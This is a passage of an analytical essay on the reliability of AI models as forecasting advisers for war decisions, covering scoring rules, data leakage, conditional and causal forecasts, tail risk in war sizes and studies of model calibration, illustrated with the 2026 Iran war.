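The scoring method also rewards overconfidence. If an event has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% will score 0.58 on average, while one who says 100% will score 0.70. GPT-5.4 came last with 0.63, possibly in part because it was more cautious. Li and colleagues acknowledge the scoring problem and treat the scores as secondary to the models' reasoning. Under a proper scoring rule, such as the Brier score, forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

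The models' forecasts were also inconsistent. GPT-5.4's scores imply that on February 27 it gave a 75% chance that the United States would strike Iran. Asked separately, it gave a 60% chance that Washington would prioritize sanctions or diplomacy over military action. For each of the five models, the two probabilities added up to between 126% and 140%. The questions are not exact opposites, and the second asked what Washington "could" do, which may have led to higher probabilities. Still, the models seem to overestimate the likelihood of whichever possibility they are asked about, as the officials in Friedman's survey tended to do.

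Before the strikes, all five models predicted a fairly swift and clean resolution. Their timelines were still short in the first days of fighting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 predicted two to eight weeks of intense combat before a framework for a ceasefire, and GPT-5.4 predicted that the fighting would ease within four weeks and that an interim agreement would come within three months. By March 6 the models were describing a war of attrition, and they typically predicted a fragile pause within four to eight weeks and a lasting settlement only after months or years. Li and colleagues did not score these answers, but Iranian forces were still hitting American targets in late November. The models came from five companies, but they were all given the same articles, so their agreement was little reason to expect a short war.

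Some leakage may have affected this study too. One question, set on February 28, asked whether Iran would retaliate for the first strikes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 95%. But its published answer mentions that Mojtaba Khamenei had become supreme leader, which Li and colleagues date to March 3, and that Iran had already fired missiles at American bases, which was the retaliation it was supposed to predict. The likeliest explanation is that news sites had updated some articles after their original publication dates. The published answers from the other four models show no sign of leakage, and we can't tell from one example how much it raised the scores. But if leakage can occur in a test designed to prevent it, it will almost certainly occur in a casual test on an old war.

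### Always yes and always no

Models that do well on a heavily reported war may do badly on a neglected one. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) counted English-language news articles per violent event in 22 countries and found about 0.3 for Myanmar and 64 for Israel. She then asked two models, in 660 cases, whether deaths in armed conflict in a given country would exceed the recent level by more than 30% over a given 30-day period.

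Llama-3.3-70B predicted that violence would escalate in all 210 cases from the seven most neglected countries. It escalated in 53, so the model was wrong 157 times. GPT-4o predicted no escalation in all 120 cases from the four most heavily covered countries (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland). It missed all five escalations there, including the one in Israel in October 2023.

Nemkova concludes that the models categorize countries instead of forecasting events. Llama's answers fit that conclusion well. GPT-4o's answers are less damning than they sound, because "no" was right in 115 of the 120 cases. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who thought every month had a 4% chance of escalation would also have said no each time. Forcing a choice between yes and no hides the difference between 4% and 40%, which would matter to a leader deciding whether to evacuate an embassy.

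The models also had very little information, because the main test gave them only the country's name and the dates, without news or figures. The test therefore measured recall from training. Nemkova also built a simple statistical model from eleven measures of recent violence, leaving out which country they came from. In the heavily covered countries, it caught all five escalations but raised about 17 false alarms. In the neglected ones, 29% of its alarms were correct, compared with 25% of Llama's. This small improvement suggests that escalation from month to month is hard for anyone to predict.

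Giving language models relevant data can apparently make their forecasts worse. When Nemkova gave Llama and GPT-4o the number of violent events over the previous three months, both did worse overall on F1, a measure that penalizes missed escalations and false alarms. Llama's score fell from 0.374 to 0.252 and GPT-4o's from 0.333 to 0.168, though GPT-4o caught three of the five escalations it had previously missed in the heavily covered countries.

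Both models date from 2024, and neither had a scaffold. Current systems would probably do much better on average, although stronger models can be worse at forecasting extreme outcomes. The study also shows how an adviser can look sensible by rating Myanmar as dangerous and Poland as safe, without being able to predict which months in Myanmar will be worse. Testers should therefore check how well it distinguishes between months within each country, as well as between countries.

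### Where the percentage comes from

The usual way to get a probability from an AI adviser is to ask the model to write one. Li and colleagues did this, and Qwen's published reasoning shows that the resulting number can depend only loosely on the evidence. On whether Iran would retaliate, Qwen first arrived at a range of 85% to 95%. It then cited a news report that put the chance of a different event, an American strike, at 90%, and gave 90% for retaliation.

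Xiong and colleagues (2024), cited in Nemkova and Indukuri's *What Drives LLM Self-Reflection?* (2026), found that the probabilities language models state are systematically miscalibrated, mostly because the models are overconfident. Nemkova and Indukuri's own experiment points to a more basic weakness than miscalibration. They gave Llama-3.3-70B detailed evidence on 310 cases of possible escalation in Sudan, Ethiopia, Somalia, Myanmar and Ukraine, and recorded the model's stated confidence. Even after they fitted a correction to turn that confidence into the best probabilities they could, the Brier score was 0.166.

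Violence escalated in 21% of the cases, so a forecaster who answered 21% every time would also have had a Brier score of 0.166. Even after correction, the model's confidence scored no better than the base rate. Asking the model to reflect on its doubts changed many of its yes-or-no answers, and the best version of this method caught 68% of escalations, up from 39%, but the Brier score barely changed. A current model with a good scaffold may well do better, but a leader's staff should compare any adviser's probabilities with the base rate before trusting them.

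Another method takes the probability from the model's calculations instead of asking the model to write a number. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. A tester can ask a yes-or-no question and read off the probability of "yes". OpenAI reported in 2023 that such probabilities from GPT-4 were well calibrated on exam questions before it trained the model to be a helpful assistant, and noticeably less so afterwards. Nemkova and Indukuri also cite 2022 research in which models were worse at predicting whether they could answer unfamiliar kinds of questions correctly, and questions about a new war are unfamiliar almost by definition.

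Token probabilities are more useful as forecasts when a model answers quickly than when it writes a long analysis first. If a model has just written three pages arguing that a neighboring country will give in, and the next word is its yes-or-no answer, that word is almost certain to be "yes". The probability of "yes" then measures how well the word fits the argument, even if the argument is wrong.

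The third method is to ask the same question many times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and see how much the answers vary. The tester can treat seven "yes" answers in ten runs as a probability of 70%, or average the probabilities that the runs give. Wide variation suggests that the answer depends on small accidents of reasoning. Agreement is less informative, because every run may start from the same mistake. When Nemkova and Indukuri had Llama-3.3-70B forecast escalation in Myanmar three times without any reflection, none of the runs correctly predicted any escalation. Repeated runs will also agree almost perfectly if the randomness is set to zero, as it was in Nemkova's test of 660 cases, whether or not the model has good grounds for its answer.

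An AI adviser's 70% could therefore be a number the model wrote, the probability it assigned to the word "yes", or the result of seven runs out of ten answering "yes". Staff who want to rely on its track record need to know which method produced the figure, because good calibration under one method does not guarantee good calibration under another.

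## Forecasting what an attack would cause

A president considering air strikes can partly decide whether there will be a war, and needs an AI adviser to estimate what would happen with and without an attack. The tests in the previous section mostly covered events that the forecaster couldn't influence, so good scores on them don't show that AI can make these estimates.

An ordinary forecast gives the probability that the neighbor's government will accept the president's terms within six months. A conditional forecast gives the probability that it will accept them if the president attacks. A causal forecast estimates how much the attack itself would change the probability of acceptance.

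Conditional and causal forecasts can differ greatly. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking in 2025 whether the American economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win the 2026 election. They might win because the economy is already bad, and it might stay bad afterward. A forecaster could therefore correctly answer yes even if a Democratic victory did no harm.

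### When leaders attack the weak

Suppose there have been 100 crises like the president's (the numbers here are invented). The enemy was weak in half of them, with a divided government and an army short of fuel, and strong in the other half. Leaders mostly attacked the weak enemies.

| Enemy | Crises | Attacks | Enemy gave in after an attack | Enemy gave in without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
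| Weak | 50 | 40 | 30 of 40 (75%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Strong | 50 | 10 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 40 (10%) |
| All | 100 | 50 | 32 of 50 (64%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

Attacking raises the chance that the enemy gives in by only 15 percentage points if the enemy is weak and 10 if it is strong. An adviser who knows only the bottom row will say that the enemy gives in 64% of the time if a leader attacks and 20% of the time if not. Both figures are accurate, but a president would naturally conclude from them that attacking adds 44 points. Most of that difference arises because leaders chose to attack enemies who were likely to give in anyway. If this president's enemy is strong, an attack ordered now has a 20% chance of success.

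The base rate from the president's ten earlier air campaigns has the same weakness, because leaders chose when to launch those too.

The adviser can correct the error here by finding out whether the enemy is weak. *Forecasting Associations, Not Interventions* (2026) proves more generally that even an ideal predictor trained on past records reproduces the associations in them, and that the resulting error disappears if the predictor's information accounts for everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome. *From Forecasting to World Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a store's prices and weekly sales. A model can forecast sales well because low prices coincided with high sales, yet be wrong about what would happen if the store set a new price. Adding the missing cause to the model's inputs fixes this, but only if someone recorded it. Leaders often attack on the basis of secret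 intelligence, which may never reach the histories that a language model learns from.

Both papers study models that forecast series of numbers. A language model is also trained on historians' explanations of why wars went as they did, so it may be able to reason about causes, but it may not do so when someone asks it an "if" question.

As Fey and Ramsay argue, a rival's decision to fight is evidence of the rival's strength. But the president's own order to attack is not evidence about the enemy, so an adviser should not raise its estimate of success because "leaders usually attack when they expect to win."

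### What AI does with an "if"

The evidence that AI is worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones is thin. Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested this around November 2025, and that the models of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions and seemed not to fully understand the concept. The institute does not appear to have published the test, and Alexander gives no scores, so the size of the gap is unknown.

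Models have improved since. The experts Alexander spoke to expected AI to get better at conditional forecasting gradually. They thought it was still worse than top superforecasters, but would not guess how it compared with an average smart person. The institute is developing a new test that should measure this better within months.

A model's forecast can also mislead when the model interprets the condition correctly. In *Introducing Decision Forecasts*, an employee of FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, describes asking Claude Opus 5 about a legislated American pause in training the most advanced AI. The model estimated a 62% chance of an AI disaster causing over $1 billion in damage if the pause became law, and an 8% chance if it did not. It gave the law only a 1.5% chance of passing, and reasoned that a shock big enough to get it through Congress would probably cause the damage too,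 so the higher figure did not mean that a pause would cause disasters.

The same could easily happen with a war. If an adviser is asked what would follow if the president attacks, it may imagine a provocation serious enough to prompt the attack, such as a massacre at an embassy. Some of the bloodshed in its forecast would then come from the provocation rather than the attack, and a leader who saw only the two percentages could not tell.

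### Putting the adviser in the room

In July, Alexander suggested asking an AI directly what a decision would cause. A prediction market cannot answer that question because it has to pay out on something observable. By November he had found that experts were not excited about such a prompt. They suggested forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in the decision. Ten yes-or-no circumstances produce 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a person but feasible for an AI. At least one company tries something like this, but nobody has studied how well it works. The method can only account for circumstances that someone thought to include. The staff would also have to leave out anything the attack would change, such as the price of oil, because holding it fixed would hide part of the attack's effect.

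FutureSearch's method is closer to the plain request. For what it calls a decision forecast, it tells its AI forecaster to imagine being in the room with a decision-maker who will choose soon, and to forecast the outcome under each option. The forecaster has to account for everything that follows from the choice, including how others react. The company admits that it has no general solution to causal forecasting, and says the method needs four assumptions to hold. Those assumptions suit the company's main example, a foundation deciding on a grant, better than they suit a war.

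The first assumption is that one person decides. If a committee decides, the forecaster starts reasoning about what would make the committee agree. An American president can come close to being the sole decider, but a prime minister who needs a coalition's consent is further from it. The Irish Times' *Netanyahu persuaded, Vance raised concerns* (2026) reports that many senior officials took part in the discussions before the Iran war, but that President Trump's inner circle offered little sustained opposition. Israel, however, was making its own decision. When an ally may attack anyway, a leader's decision not to attack doesn't guarantee peace, so the adviser also has to forecast what the ally will do.

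Second, the person making the decision has to give the AI the context. A foundation can hand over the whole grant application, but a president's most important facts may be secret, and a public chatbot won't have them. The president may not have them either, if agencies disagree or an ally has shared only the encouraging part of its intelligence.

The decision must also come soon, or the forecaster has to guess how the world will change in the meantime. A president asking about Iran on February 27, 2026, the day before the attack, would have met this condition. An adviser asked in January would have had to foresee any preparations Iran would make. Soon and Lee (2026), in *Iran Loads 20 Million Barrels of Oil Onto Tankers*, reported that between February 15 and 20 Iran loaded almost three times as much oil at its main export terminal as on the same dates in January, a possible sign that it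 was preparing for an American attack.

Finally, the decision must be hard to undo, as killing a country's supreme leader is. A decision not to attack can be reversed the next morning, so the staff should specify how long the restraint would last, for instance "no attack for six months". Leaders also decide repeatedly whether to keep fighting, so an adviser asked about "the war" has to guess at each later choice. The staff can avoid this problem by asking about the first night of strikes.

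A decision forecast therefore best suits a narrow military choice that a president will make within days, with the alternative spelled out. Even then, its accuracy is uncertain. FutureSearch says it seems to work as well as a great human forecaster giving advice, but bases this on reading the AI's reasoning, and the track record it cites is for the underlying forecaster rather than for decision forecasts. The company also offers ordinary conditional forecasts and, according to its *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, produces both branches together to keep them consistent. Consistent branches can still reflect a correlation, as the 62% and 8% did.

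### Replaying the same game

Nobody can directly check a causal forecast about a real war, because the president either attacks or does not. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) avoids this problem by using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled nations found cities, develop technology and fight.

Researchers stop a game at turn 60 and give an AI model a report of its state, which in one example is about 300 lines of text and tables. The model then answers questions about later turns, such as whether a nation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. To test causal forecasts, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing in the copy and play it on. They ask the model for a forecast with and without telling it about the change, and compare both answers with what happened in the altered game.

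The experiments so far cover two changes, switching a nation's government to a republic and adding 500 gold to its treasury. For both changes, telling the models about the change brought the forecasts of all nine closer to the outcome on average. The gains were small, between 0.013 and 0.062.

A separate check on Claude Opus 4.5 was less encouraging. Its Brier score was 0.169 without a condition, 0.165 with an "if" clause that changed nothing, and 0.360 with the real switch to a republic. That last score is much worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. This model evidently was not confused by the word "if", but it seems to have struggled to predict the consequences of the change. Both results could be true if the altered games were harder to predict, and hearing about the change helped but not enough to make up for that.

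Neither change was an attack. Testers could have a nation declare war in one copy and keep the peace in the other, ideally repeating the comparison many times with different random events. Lee and colleagues propose repeated runs, but so far they score each forecast against a single run, so the effect of a change is mixed with luck.

There are good reasons to doubt that the gap between ordinary, conditional and causal forecasts is similar in the game and in real wars, although Alexander thinks the game may resemble reality in this respect. The game's reports show every nation's treasury and military strength, which real governments try to hide. Its opponents also follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill against them may not carry over to adversaries who adapt as people do. The method would be most useful for finding advisers that fail even in this simple world.

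### Breaking victory into parts

A causal forecast also needs a more definite outcome than "victory." In February, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu of Israel made several predictions to Trump about a joint war, including that Iran was too weak to close the Strait of Hormuz or attack its neighbors. The predictions have largely not come true, according to The Times of Israel's *Top Trump aides told him PM’s prewar regime change forecast was ‘farcical’*, but people could check each one because they were separate claims.

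The president in the invented example could ask an adviser for the following estimates. Each covers the six months after the decision, and "no attack" means the president orders none during that time.

| Part of "victory" | Question | Attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military result | Are at least 25 of the neighbor's 30 missile sites unusable at the end? | 60% | 2% |
| Political aim | Has its government accepted the president's written terms? | 30% | 20% |
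| Duration | Do the two sides exchange strikes in the sixth month? | 45% | 5% |
| Losses | Have more than 500 of the president's own troops died? | 25% | 1% |
| Spread | Have a third country's forces joined the fighting? | 20% | 3% |

The attack would probably disable the missile sites but would add only ten percentage points to the chance of achieving its political aim. It is for the president to judge whether that is worth the risks in the last three rows.

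The exact wording of a forecast question matters, as the Iran war has shown. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by early May, US intelligence agencies had found that Iran had restored access to 30 of its 33 missile sites along the strait, while the administration was publicly describing Iran's military as shattered. Asking whether the strikes hit the sites could have produced a different answer from asking whether Iran could use them two months later.

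The staff should write down the political aim before the first strike. Otherwise, the government can later claim that its aim was whatever it happened to achieve. Kenneth Pollack, a former CIA analyst, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the aim in Iran had been regime change. By that standard, the war had failed as of late November, when Khamenei's son was in power.

A forecast of how long a war will last needs to define when the war ends. In March a White House official still described a war of four to six weeks, according to Treene, Cohen and colleagues in *US furiously seeks to avert potential monthslong closure of Strait of Hormuz*. A ceasefire took effect on April 8, the United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, and Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) reported another truce in August. In late November, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026)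 reported that the two countries were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at first. Under a rule such as "the war ends on the first day of a 90-day period without strikes," no one could have declared it over in April.

Spread has similar problems. In August an energy analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) said that an average of 6 to 7 million barrels of oil a day had left the Gulf over the previous month. The highest seven-day average was nearly 10 million, and the highest single day was 14 million. If the staff had defined the strait as closed below 8 million barrels a day, it would have counted as closed by the monthly average but open by the highest seven-day average. They would have to choose both the threshold and the averaging period in advance.

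### Claude's four scenarios for Iran

Alex de Waal, a researcher at Tufts University and the World Peace Foundation, asked Claude to write a 2,000-word memo from the national security adviser to the president on what might happen if the United States joined Israel in an attack that began with the killing of Iran's supreme leader. He told Claude to use only material public by February 26, 2026, and describes the exercise in World Peace Foundation's *Should President Trump Have Consulted Claude on Iran?* Claude took about four minutes. The resulting memo, World Peace Foundation's *Risks and Scenarios* (2026), contains four scenarios.

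| Scenario | Probability |
|---|---|
| Rapid Iranian political collapse | 10–15% |
| Prolonged regional war | 40–50% |
| Strategic stalemate and hardline consolidation | 35–45% |
| A deal with factions of Iran's Revolutionary Guards | "Speculative" |

De Waal interprets "speculative" as near zero, though Claude gave no number and called the deal only "a lower-probability possibility".

If exactly one scenario must happen, the forecast is coherent only if one number can be picked from each range so that they add up to 100%. That is possible here, because the lower ends of the three numerical ranges add up to 85% and the upper ends to 110%. The midpoints, for example, add up to 97.5%, which leaves 2.5% for the deal.

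But the scenarios overlap, because almost any war that fits Claude's description of the prolonged war also fits its description of the stalemate. The prolonged war lasts months to years and brings neither regime change nor the decisive destruction of Iran's nuclear program. In the stalemate, the attack fails to achieve its aims, the Islamic Republic survives and the United States bears prolonged costs.

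The actual war fits both possibilities, so nobody could say which of the two probabilities to score as correct. Strikes continued into a ninth month, and the Houthis, Iran's allies in Yemen, were attacking Saudi oil facilities. Iran's government survived, and a US official quoted in Daily Sabah's *US intelligence says Iran can withstand Hormuz blockade for months* said that its leadership had become more radical. If Claude meant the two possibilities to be mutually exclusive, together they imply a roughly 75% to 90% chance that the attack would achieve neither aim, which is a clear and useful forecast. If they overlap, the memo counts some futures twice and the total of about 100% is meaningless.

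The confusion arises because one scenario is mainly about how long the war lasts and how far it spreads, while the other is mainly about who governs Iran afterwards. Asking about these separately would have avoided the confusion. It would also have covered the case where the government collapses after a year of fighting, which fits none of the four scenarios.

The memo also does not forecast what would happen if the United States did not attack. It lists alternatives such as sanctions and covert sabotage, but not how likely they were to work. Claude also wrote that the question was "not whether Israel will act". The alternative to a joint attack would then be an Israeli attack, which Claude said might draw the United States in anyway. Some of the harms in the memo would have occurred in either case, and a president could not tell from it how many were avoidable.

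### A memo written after the attack

De Waal checked the memo's sources and found that all dated from February 26 or earlier. But the name of the published file suggests that he requested the memo on March 23, more than three weeks into the war, so information about what had already happened could easily have leaked into it.

Claude wrote that the Defense Intelligence Agency thought Iran could disrupt the strait for one to six months. This looks like leakage, because Treene and colleagues reported the same estimate on March 20, describing it as an internal assessment that had circulated in the Pentagon in recent weeks. Unless a matching estimate was public before the war, Claude probably got it from the news coverage in March.

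Claude also mentioned that Iran had tripled its oil exports since mid-February, which it could have known without hindsight because Soon and Lee had reported it on February 25. They called the increase a possible sign that Iran expected an attack. Claude presented it as preparation for closing the strait, which is a bigger claim and may come partly from hindsight.

The memo's main warning was that Iran would close the strait. Years of American war games had pointed to this, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer, so anyone could have made the warning without hindsight. A president who read it on February 26 would have been better informed, but the warning is weak evidence that Claude can foresee how wars go.

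De Waal also included part of the answer in his prompt. He knew by then that the war had begun with the killing of Khamenei, and he told Claude to assume the killing. He asked how Iran "will retaliate", so Claude did not have to work out whether it would.

Telling a model to ignore later events is a poor substitute for collecting its forecasts before those events happen. In *ChatMacro* (Alam, Boyle and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT forecast inflation about as well as established methods when prompted to answer as if it were in the past, but its forecasts collected in real time were largely inaccurate and out of date.

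The nearest equivalent for Iran is a test by Li and colleagues, who gave five models only news from before the first strikes. All five expected a fairly quick and clean resolution. The comparison is loose because the questions were different and de Waal does not say which version of Claude he used.

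## Model error, extreme outcomes and what nobody listed

Before the first strikes on Iran, five AI models predicted a fairly quick and clean war. Their predictions may have relied on a false assumption about Iran's government, given too little weight to a small chance of a very long war, or left out something nobody had thought of. A single probability doesn't show these possible errors, and an adviser has to deal with each differently.

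### When the analysis may be wrong

Suppose the neighbor has blockaded a port, and the president asks whether air strikes would reopen it within a month. The adviser's main analysis gives an 80% chance of success. It assumes that the crews of the neighbor's coastal missile batteries will stop firing once they lose contact with the capital. The adviser thinks there is a 25% chance that the analysis is wrong, most likely because of this assumption. If it is wrong, the adviser uses the base rate for attacks on similar blockades, which have succeeded 40% of the time.

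The overall probability is a weighted average. If *w* is the chance that the analysis is wrong, *m* is the probability from the main analysis and *b* is the probability if that analysis is wrong, then

P(success) = (1 − *w*) × *m* + *w* × *b* = 0.75 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.70

The adviser should report the 80% and the 40% as well as the 70%. If the president is willing to attack only when the chance of success is at least 60%, the 70% alone is a reason to go ahead. But 80% and 40% are on opposite sides of 60%, so finding out whether the crews will fire without orders could change the decision. Spies might be able to find that out within a week, but a president who hears only "70%" has no reason to wait for them.

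Model error also matters when several forecasts depend on the same assumption. Suppose the neighbor has blockaded five ports and the adviser gives the attack to reopen each one a 70% chance of success. If the five attacks were unrelated, the chance that all of them fail would be 0.3^5, or about 1 in 400. But crews who have learned to fire without orders at one port have probably learned it at the others. If the main analysis is right, each attack has an 80% chance of success, and the chance that all five fail is 0.2^5, or about 1 in 3,000. If it is wrong, each has a 40% chance, and the chance that all five fail is 0.6^5, or about 8%. With a 75% chance that the main analysis is right, the overall chance of five failures is about 2%, eight times what it would be if the attacks were unrelated.

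Model error matters most when the main analysis gives a very small probability. The essay *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* describes a hypothetical election model that gives the incumbent a 999,999,999 in a billion chance of winning. Nobody should be that confident, because the chance that the model is wrong is far higher than one in a billion. Similarly, an adviser might put the chance that the neighbor uses a nuclear weapon at 1 in 10,000 because intelligence agencies think the neighbor has none. If there is a 5% chance that the agencies are wrong, and a 2% chance of nuclear use in that case, the overall chance is about 1 in 900, nearly all of it from the possibility that the agencies are wrong.

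The method's weak point is *w*, which is usually a rough guess. In the port example, the overall probability would be 76% with a *w* of 10% and 60% with a *w* of 50%. The base rate is also a crude substitute. If the crews keep firing, the attack may go worse than the average past attack, because in some past attacks the crews stopped firing.

Staff can also count the same doubt twice. If an adviser's 80% forecasts on similar questions have come true 80% of the time, that record already includes the cases in which its reasoning was wrong, so the staff should not lower a new 80% forecast to allow for such errors. They should make that correction only when the adviser has no such record or the war is unlike those in the record.

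### Wars have no typical size

Tail risk is the small chance of an outcome far worse than the typical one. It is especially important in war because wars vary so much in size. The median war between states has killed 7,900 people in battle, according to *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025), while the Second World War killed more than 16 million.

Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, imagines that human heights varied as much as the sizes of wars do, with the average American still about 1.7 meters tall. About 180 million Americans would then be 17 centimeters tall, 10,000 would be as tall as a giraffe, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone who estimated the average from the first thousand people in a line would probably get it badly wrong.

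Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist, argued in the 1940s that war sizes follow a heavy-tailed curve called a power law, in which the probability that a war kills *x* people is proportional to *x*^−α, where α is a constant. In work first published in 2018, Clauset tested this on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. The curve fitted the wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with an α of about 1.53. On that curve, about 30% of the wars that reach 10,000 deaths also reach 100,000, and about 9% reach a million.

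A power law with an α below 2 has no finite average, but war deaths must have one, because no war can kill more people than exist. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, Cirillo and Taleb (2015) therefore used the world's population as an upper limit. They studied 565 conflicts since the year 1, adjusted the deaths for population growth, and estimated that the true average was roughly two to three times the recorded one. The recorded average is too low because the rare, enormous wars that would raise it the most are mostly missing from any sample. The old records are poor (estimates for one rebellion in eighth-century China range from 8 million to 36 million dead), but Cirillo and Taleb found a similarly heavy tail when they randomly removed or altered some of the data.

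Suppose a president is considering a war that has a 90% chance of killing 5,000 people, a 9% chance of killing 50,000 and a 1% chance of killing 2 million. The expected number of deaths is 4,500 + 4,500 + 20,000, or 29,000, and more than two-thirds of that total comes from the 1% case. If an adviser leaves out that case, its forecast will look right 99 times in 100 even though it omits most of the expected deaths.

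### Has the risk of a huge war fallen?

Scholars disagree about whether large wars have become less likely since the Second World War. Clauset counts a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle. Such a war began every 6.2 years on average between 1823 and 1939, but every 12.8 years between 1940 and 2003. To see whether luck could explain the difference, he simulated many histories in which the risk never changed. About 62% of them contained a period at least as long and as peaceful as the one after 1940. He calculates that the peaceful pattern would have to last roughly another century before it became convincing evidence of a change. If the risk has stayed the same, there is a 43% chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War within 100 years.

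Cirillo and Taleb also think it is too early to tell. Wars that killed at least 5 million people have begun about 93 years apart on average, so several decades without one prove little. The political scientist Bear Braumoeller found that states started fewer wars after the Cold War, but that wars had not become less deadly, according to the Mershon Center's *What's preventing the next world war?* (2019).

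Other researchers do find a change. *Statistical sightings of better angels* (Nygård, Hjort and Cunen, 2020) modeled wars of all sizes, not only the largest, and identified 1950 as the most likely year in which wars between states became less deadly. *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths* (Fagan and colleagues, 2019) found shifts around 1910 and 1950, roughly when the era of the world wars began and ended.

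Part of the disagreement is about whether to divide deaths by population. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds little evidence of a decline in the raw numbers but finds one after adjusting for population. Clauset objects that dividing by the world's population implies that a war in Yemen should become more violent if Canada's population doubles. The adjusted figure is still a sensible measure of an average person's risk of dying in battle, but a president who wants to know how many people a particular war might kill needs the raw numbers.

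Clauset's test also can't rule out a substantial decline, because too few wars have occurred since 1945 to distinguish reliably between an α of 1.5 and one of 1.7. Yet wars 10,000 times the minimum size would be about six times as common with an α of 1.5. Several other heavy-tailed curves fit the known wars about as well as a power law, but give quite different probabilities for wars larger than any since 1945. Braumoeller estimated that a war that passes 1,000 battle deaths has about a 2% chance of becoming as devastating to the countries fighting it as the First World War. An adviser could start from that figure, but should explain how much it depends on the choice of curve.

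The two camps disagree less about the chance of an extremely deadly war. The *Hemoclysm Working Paper* quotes Steven Pinker, the best-known proponent of the view that violence has declined, as writing that a war killing 100 million people was extremely unlikely but "not astronomically unlikely".

Clauset and Walter's team examined yearly battle deaths from 1946 to 2008 and found that the largest wars mostly became large by escalating, rather than by starting with intense fighting or lasting unusually long. Each additional year of war carried about a 10% risk that yearly deaths would roughly double and a 1% risk that they would increase at least tenfold. If those risks are independent from year to year, four more years of fighting carry about a 34% risk of at least one doubling and a 4% risk of at least one tenfold increase.

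These rates come mostly from civil wars, because the data included only 22 wars of other kinds. Very large civil wars tended to calm down somewhat, but Clauset and colleagues found no such tendency in large wars between states. Braumoeller argues that this is because leaders hate to lose, so they make a series of decisions that each seem reasonable, and perhaps reversible, and end up in a catastrophe nobody intended. An adviser should therefore estimate the chance of an extreme outcome before the first strike and update it before each decision to continue.

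### Stronger models with worse forecasts

To convey tail risk, an adviser has to forecast a whole range of possible outcomes. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that stronger AI models can be worse at this than weaker ones when something is growing faster and faster but may suddenly stop.

Their main test used reports on paused games of Freeciv, as in the work on causal forecasts by Lee and colleagues. In one example, a nation's treasury has grown from 50 to 279 gold in 60 turns. A language model must forecast a quantity such as the treasury, population or number of cities on a later turn. Because each game is new, its outcome can't be in any model's training data.

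Instead of one probability, the model gives five percentiles: the 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th. A 90th percentile of 1,000 gold means that the model sees a 90% chance of an outcome below 1,000. Merrill and colleagues scored these forecasts with the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*z*) − 1[*y* ≤ *z*])² d*z*

Here *y* is the outcome, *F*(*z*) is the stated probability that the outcome will be at most *z*, and the bracket equals 1 if the outcome was at most *z* and 0 otherwise. The result is the Brier score for the question "Will it be at most *z*?", added up over every possible *z*, so lower is better.

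They then compared 28 models' forecasting scores with their general ability on standard tests. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that stronger models always forecast better, and −1 that they always forecast worse. The correlation was +0.67 over the shortest forecasting period but −0.42 over the longest, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.72 to −0.02. The reversal appeared only for quantities that often fall, such as the treasury, which dropped by more than 40% from its peak in 91% of games. Stronger models still tended to forecast the number of technologies better, and that number cannot fall.

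The problem was at the top of the range. Stronger models detected the growth and raised their 90th percentile to follow it, so when the growth stopped, that percentile was far above the outcome. Their 10th percentile was as accurate as that of weaker models.

But the models sometimes set their upper extremes too low. Over the longest period, for the quantities that could fall, 39% of outcomes were above the stated 90th percentile, when only 10% should have been. Stronger models came closer to 10%, but their misses in the other direction were so large that their average score was worse than the weaker models'.

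### Why an ordinary score misses this

Suppose two advisers each give a 20% chance that a war will kill more than 10,000 people. Adviser A's 90th percentile is 20,000 deaths, and adviser B's is 2 million. The war kills 2,000. Both advisers get the same Brier score on the yes-or-no question, 0.2² or 0.04, even though B's 90th percentile was a hundred times A's.

A score for the 90th percentile itself would separate them. The standard penalty is a tenth of the gap between the stated figure and the outcome when the outcome is lower, and nine-tenths when it is higher. Adviser A would lose 1,800 points and B 199,800, so B's high figure scores worse in ordinary wars. It scores better in a catastrophe. If the war had killed a million people, A would have lost 882,000 points and B only 100,000.

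Merrill and colleagues found the same thing in their data. When they converted the models' percentiles into probabilities of exceeding a single threshold and calculated Brier scores, stronger models did better, with a correlation of +0.50, but they did worse on the same forecasts under CRPS, with a correlation of −0.51. Most AI forecasting tests, including ForecastBench, use only single-threshold questions, so they would not reveal the problem.

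### Epidemics, house prices and hyperinflation

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues generated 50 artificial epidemics in which infections grew exponentially until a public health measure reduced them. The models were given only the first 60 days, as unlabeled numbers, and stronger models again forecast worse (−0.62). When growth was linear and ended in a similar crash, stronger models did better (+0.61). An appendix instead reports no relationship for linear growth, but neither finding suggests that a crash alone causes the problem.

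The pattern also appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices before the 2008 crash and 12 episodes of hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose these because the growth was known to have stopped, so those cases cannot show how often the problem arises in practice. The measles data are better evidence because they cover every suitable American season from 1928 to 1962, or 1,339 seasons counted state by state. For measles forecasts 16 weeks ahead, the correlation was −0.42. Influenza, which grew less explosively, showed no reversal.

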